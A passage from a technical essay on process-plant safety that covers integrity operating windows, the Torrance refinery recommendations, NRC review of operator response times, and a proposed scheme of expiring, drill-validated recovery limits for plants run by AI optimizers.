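Refineries already review one kind of limit, the integrity operating window, much more often than every five years. This window is a range for a variable, such as acidity or temperature, within which equipment corrodes or weakens at a predictable and acceptable rate. The American Petroleum Institute's *Integrity Operating Windows* (2021), the second edition of its recommended practice 584, covers how to set, review and update these windows. According to the trade publication Inspectioneering, the practice has three classes of limit. Exceeding a critical limit typically does damage within hours to days, and exceeding a standard limit typically does damage within weeks to months. Informational limits concern long-term damage.

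A refinery metallurgist writing in CEP (2020), the magazine of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, recommends that the people responsible for a unit meet at least quarterly, and ideally monthly, to review variables that are approaching their limits. After every turnaround, they should check whether inspectors found unexpected damage and, if so, revise the limits. When one of these people leaves, the plant should give the successor formal training, because an informal conversation probably isn't enough.

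This is close to what recovery limits need, but API's document explicitly excludes windows for normal process control and for avoiding operating errors. A reactor can be within every integrity window, corroding slowly and predictably, even when the crew does not have time to recover it. API does recommend managing the windows in a common system with all other operating limits, so a plant could review recovery limits at the same quarterly meeting.

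After the Torrance explosion, the refinery was advised to tie risk evaluation to an event instead of a date. According to CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary*, it should evaluate the risk whenever safety-critical equipment runs past its inspection or maintenance interval. The evaluation has to cover every mode of operation, including start-up, shutdown and Safe Park, the standby state in which the worn valve failed. According to another *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (CSB, 2018), the refinery should also specify, for every mode, what each safety-critical device has to do, how to test that it can, and what follows if it fails.

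These recommendations would have addressed the test that showed the Torrance valve could move but not that it could seal. But they are addressed to one refinery and cover only equipment. No comparable trigger exists for a crew that is overdue for practice. In May 2018 CSB closed both recommendations as acceptable, based on the new owner's account of its procedures and reviews.

### Guidance on AI in industrial control

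The rules above were written without learned optimizers in mind. In December 2025 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and partner agencies published nonbinding guidance on using AI in operational technology, the hardware and software that runs physical equipment. The guidance includes both problems that matter here, that operators who rely on AI can lose the skills they need when it fails and that a model can become less accurate as plant conditions move away from its training data.

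Model drift and operator skill need separate checks. Engineers can detect drift by comparing the model's predictions with measurements, and can often correct it by retraining the model. Retraining the model doesn't improve the crew's skills, and it can make checking them more urgent, because a more accurate model lets an optimizer like BCOOLER run closer to a limit and gives operators fewer reasons to intervene.

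### Why reviewing one change at a time fails

In most plants, a maintenance engineer decides when to clean the cooler, a training manager decides when operators need a refresher, and a control engineer approves the next version of the optimizer. Each can be right about a single change and still miss the combined effect.

For example, the time available to recover the self-heating reactor from a 2 K deviation is 10 × ln(dmax/2) minutes. When the plant was new, dmax was 12 K and the crew needed 10 minutes. Suppose fouling has since halved dmax to 6 K, and lack of practice has slowed the crew to 15 minutes.

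| Condition | Available time | Required time | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cooler, practiced crew | 17.9 min | 10 min | 7.9 min |
| Fouled cooler, practiced crew | 11.0 min | 10 min | 1.0 min |
| Clean cooler, unpracticed crew | 17.9 min | 15 min | 2.9 min |
| Fouled cooler, unpracticed crew | 11.0 min | 15 min | −4.0 min |

The maintenance engineer assumes a practiced crew and finds a minute to spare, while the training manager assumes a clean cooler and finds almost three. Both approve, but the crew will be four minutes late because neither review considered a fouled cooler and a less practiced crew together.

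Adding the separate losses works here because fouling affects only the available time and crew practice affects only the required time, but it doesn't always work. Suppose the crew doesn't slow down, but an optimizer moves the reactor to a hotter point where τ falls from 10 minutes to 8. With a clean cooler, this reduces the margin by 5.4 minutes, while fouling alone reduces it by 6.9. Subtracting both from the original 7.9 gives a shortfall of 4.4 minutes, but the true shortfall is 3.0 because both changes reduce the available time and their effects overlap. In other cases, the combined loss could be larger than the sum. The safe method is to recalculate both the available and required times from current values, whichever change prompted the review.

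### How nuclear plants check operator times

Nuclear regulators have made this comparison routine. The NRC says a modification needs a human-factors review if it could affect safety and it changes people's tasks, the sequence of their actions, the timing or the overall workload. By that test, an optimizer that moved a reactor to a point where operators had less time to act would need a review even if no valve or screen had changed.

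The review described in NRC's *Guidance for the Review of Changes to Human Actions* (NUREG-1764) begins by sorting human actions into three levels of risk. To measure an action's importance, analysts assume that operators always fail at it and calculate how much the risk of core damage rises. Actions whose failure adds little risk get a minimal review or none.

The plant has to test the most important actions with the people who will perform them. Trainers and engineers may not stand in for licensed operators. More than one crew must take part, and the plant should consider the smallest crew allowed on shift as well as the usual one. The plant tests control room actions on its training simulator and can test actions elsewhere with a mock-up or a drill in the plant, adding time for protective clothing where necessary. The reviewers then compare the measured times with the time available.

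After this full validation, plants must monitor whether operators keep the necessary skills, for example during regular simulator training, and correct any decline before it threatens safety. The NRC doesn't intend them to repeat the full validation periodically. Plants can fit the monitoring into existing training. In the United States, licensed reactor operators have to complete a requalification program at least every two years and pass an operating test every year.

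Operator times are reconsidered when a company raises a reactor's power (an uprate). More power leaves more heat to remove after a shutdown, so water boils away faster and operators have less time. In comments on a general proposal for uprating boiling-water reactors, NRC staff accepted that a lower water level after a loss of feedwater would still meet the original requirements, but they asked each plant to address how the lower level would affect the time operators have to act if other equipment also fails.

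In 2009, the licensee of Nine Mile Point 2, a reactor on Lake Ontario, applied to raise its power by about 15 percent, from 3,467 to 3,988 megawatts of heat. An uprate in 1995 had already added 4.3 percent, so the two increases together would bring the reactor to 20 percent above its original licensed power. In an invented example, operators have 30 minutes before a certain amount of water boils away. With 15 percent more heat, they would have about 26 minutes. The margin for a crew that needed 25 minutes would shrink from five minutes to about one.

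NRC's *Safety Evaluation for Extended Power Uprate* for Nine Mile Point 2 covers equipment, operating conditions and people together. It has sections on manual actions sensitive to the uprate, emergency procedures, the simulator and operator training. It also lists three feedwater heaters that the company had to replace before running at the higher power, because their tube supports were already badly worn and harsher conditions would have made the damage worse. Reviewers looking at each subject separately could easily have approved the higher power on the assumption that the heaters were sound.

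Power Magazine describes another uprate in which licensed operators tried out the changed plant on a simulator and gave feedback that helped the engineers identify problems early.

These reviews are slow. Nine Mile Point's owner was still sending NRC additional information two and a half years after applying. *Process Improvements for Power Uprate Reviews*, by the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, summarizes meetings with NRC in December 2025 on how to streamline them. The meetings followed an executive order to shorten regulatory reviews, and many more uprates are planned. A process plant can't wait that long each time its optimizer finds a cheaper operating point. But it can approve a range of points in advance if it tests the crew at the point that leaves the least time to recover the plant.

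Process plants also lack some of what the nuclear method depends on. Every US nuclear plant has a simulator of its own control room and a regulator that can withhold a license. A chemical plant may have no simulator, or one that nobody has updated since the plant was built.

### How often would a crew have to practice?

Suppose a plant keeps its crews in practice with regular drills. The table uses the Lamar University figures, despite their weaknesses, because they are the only ones measured under APC. It assumes that accuracy falls linearly from 60 percent to 54 percent over the first week and to 30 percent over the second, then stays level, and that each drill restores it to 60 percent.

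| Time between drills | Drills per year | Average accuracy | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 52 | 57% | 54% |
| 2 weeks | 26 | 50% | 30% |
| 4 weeks | 13 | 40% | 30% |
| 13 weeks | 4 | 33% | 30% |
| No drills | 0 | 30% | 30% |

On these figures, a quarterly drill is almost worthless. It raises the average by three points and leaves the crew at its lowest level for 11 weeks out of 13. Only weekly drills improve the last column, which matters more than the average because a trip can happen on any day.

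Quarterly drills look much more effective under the larger body of evidence on skill retention. If the 30 points the students lost were everything they had gained in training, and they had lost them at the meta-analysis's rate of half in about six and a half months, quarterly drills would keep average accuracy at about 57 percent, and it would never fall below 53. So a quarterly drill is either nearly useless or nearly as good as a weekly one, depending on which evidence applies to experienced operators.

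The easiest drill to organize is to switch APC off and let the operators run the plant. Strobhar told Chemical Processing that this is very expensive once a company counts the lost profit. He suggested that practicing for an hour during a shift might work better than for a week at a time, but said there were no data on when such practice would be appropriate.

With two 12-hour shifts a day, switching APC off for an hour per shift takes 730 hours a year, slightly more than the 672 hours for one full week every quarter. If APC earned $500 an hour (an invented figure), the lost earnings would be $365,000 and $336,000 a year. The advantage of the hourly version is that no operator would go more than a few days at work without practice. Crews would stay near the top row of the table if the Lamar figures apply and one hour is enough to restore the skill, but nobody has tested either condition.

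Running the plant by hand is also incomplete practice for a recovery. Operators regain their feel for the valves, but on a quiet day they won't face a runaway temperature. Switching off APC at a point outside the recoverable region could cause the accident that the practice is meant to prevent. The plant should first move to an easier operating point, which adds to the cost, or operators should practice the difficult states on a simulator. Strobhar's center planned to study simulators and very short lessons, such as a video or a few challenging questions sent to the console while APC is on. The short lessons would cost far less, but the start-up experiments suggest that questions alone preserve knowledge better than skill.

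### A proposed scheme

The scheme proposed below combines parts of the practices above, and nobody has tested the combination. It has four rules: recovery evidence expires, certain events prompt a check before the expiry date, the envelope narrows when evidence lapses, and it widens only when a crew has produced fresh evidence.

**Evidence with an expiry date.** Each record of a recovery names the crew and gives the date, the starting state, the disturbance, the condition of the main equipment, the time taken and the safe end state reached. Engineers set the expiry date by estimating how fast the spare time could disappear:

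months until expiry = (time to spare − reserve) / (largest expected loss per month)

A reserve of 2 minutes covers the ordinary differences between crews, which leaves 5.9 of the 7.9 minutes to spare. At the monthly losses assumed earlier (1.5 minutes from fouling and 0.5 from forgetting), the record stays valid for just under three months.

Engineers can extend the date without a drill if the equipment has held up better than expected. In the earlier fouling table, the available time fell by 2.2 minutes in the first two months, while the estimate allowed for 3. The unused 0.8 minutes extends the date by about 12 days. Engineers have no equivalent measurement for the crew, so they can renew that part of the allowance only by timing another recovery.

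Some changes are too sudden to be left until a limit's expiry date. The table lists events that would prompt an immediate check.

| Event | What to check first |
|---|---|
| New version of the optimizer, or a new objective | Available time at the points it now prefers |
| Optimizer approaches a point well away from any state the crew has recovered from | Available time there, and whether the old response still works |
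| Normal operation uses more than an agreed share of the cooling capacity | Available time |
| Safety-critical equipment passes its maintenance date | Whether each safe end state is still reachable |
| Member of a drilled crew leaves, or the shift loses a post | Required time for that crew |
| Real takeover takes longer than the last drill | Required time for every crew |

The engineers recalculate the whole comparison, whichever event prompts the check. If the optimizer is updated, for example, they would also account for the cooler's current condition and the current crew.

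Under current practice, a plant that forgets to review its envelope keeps the wide one. The proposal would instead narrow the envelope by default, by writing dates into the limits. For example, a limit might read "188 °C until June 30, then 184 °C unless renewed". People would still decide every limit, but they would decide in advance what happens if they don't renew it.

The plant should move to the narrower range before the deadline, gradually and with the optimizer still running, because a sudden change of limits is itself a disturbance. The narrower range also needs its own valid evidence, from a crew or a tested automatic trip, because a lower load isn't always safer, as compressor surge and the Torrance standby state show. If no range has valid evidence, the company has to choose between a planned shutdown and an immediate drill.

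A limit should be widened only on fresh evidence of recovery. As in the earlier example of the rising temperature ceiling, the slowest crew first has to recover the plant from beyond the proposed limit, but here it must do so with the reserve left over. Cleaning the cooler restores available time at once, so a plant may be able to return to an old limit after a turnaround if its crews' times are still valid.

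A plant needs the full revalidation scheme only for states in which the crew is the main protection. To identify those states, engineers can borrow the NRC's screening method by assuming that the crew always fails and working out what would happen next. Where a trip would still bring the plant to a safe state, they can focus on testing the trip.

### Costs and weak points

Drilling five crews on three disturbances from three operating states takes 45 sessions a quarter, or 180 a year. At 45 minutes each, the sessions need 135 hours a year on the simulator, plus instructors and cover for the operators away from the console. A plant without a good simulator would have to buy one or practice on the real process from mild states only. Each lapse also reduces profit, since the narrower range is usually less profitable.

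If a simulator still models the cooler as clean as it was at commissioning, a crew can pass every drill even though they might not be able to recover the real plant. Engineers would have to update the simulator with the current fouling and valve wear before each round of drills. Operators who expect a drill will also notice the disturbance faster than they would on an ordinary night shift, so engineers should add a realistic detection time or hold some drills unannounced. They should also vary the faults so that crews can't pass by memorizing the responses.

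A few successful drills are weak evidence of reliability. If five crews each pass a drill once, the true failure rate could still be 45 percent, because at that rate all five would pass about 5 percent of the time. Ruling out a failure rate of 5 percent with the same confidence takes 59 consecutive passes. Engineers learn more from the measured times than from the pass marks, since five crews that all finish with six minutes to spare are much more reassuring than five that finish with thirty seconds to spare.

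Turnover could constantly invalidate the evidence behind the envelope limits. With crews of six and 12 percent turnover a year, each crew has a 17 percent chance of losing someone in a given quarter, and the chance that at least one of five crews does is 62 percent. A plant that narrowed its envelope after every departure would rarely use the full envelope. It can avoid most of this narrowing by having the successor complete the drill with the crew before joining the shift. When someone leaves without notice, the optimizer could use a narrower range only while that crew is on duty, though changing the range at every shift change would itself disturb the plant.

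The scheme would come under the most pressure in the months before a turnaround, when equipment is weakest, evidence expires soonest, and staff are busy planning the shutdown. Managers will be tempted to grant extensions, and an extension that worked once can be used to justify the next, as happened with the reused variance at Torrance. Any exception should therefore expire, as the evidence it replaces does, and the people who grant it should have to compare the current plant with the plant described in the last valid record.

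The monthly losses in the expiry formula will be guesses at first, especially the figure for forgetting. The drills gradually replace these guesses with data, as long as each crew is timed before any refresher. Two drills three months apart show how much a crew slowed down in between. After a year or two, the results would show whether the plant's operators lose their skill as fast as the Lamar students or much more slowly, and the plant could set the interval to match.
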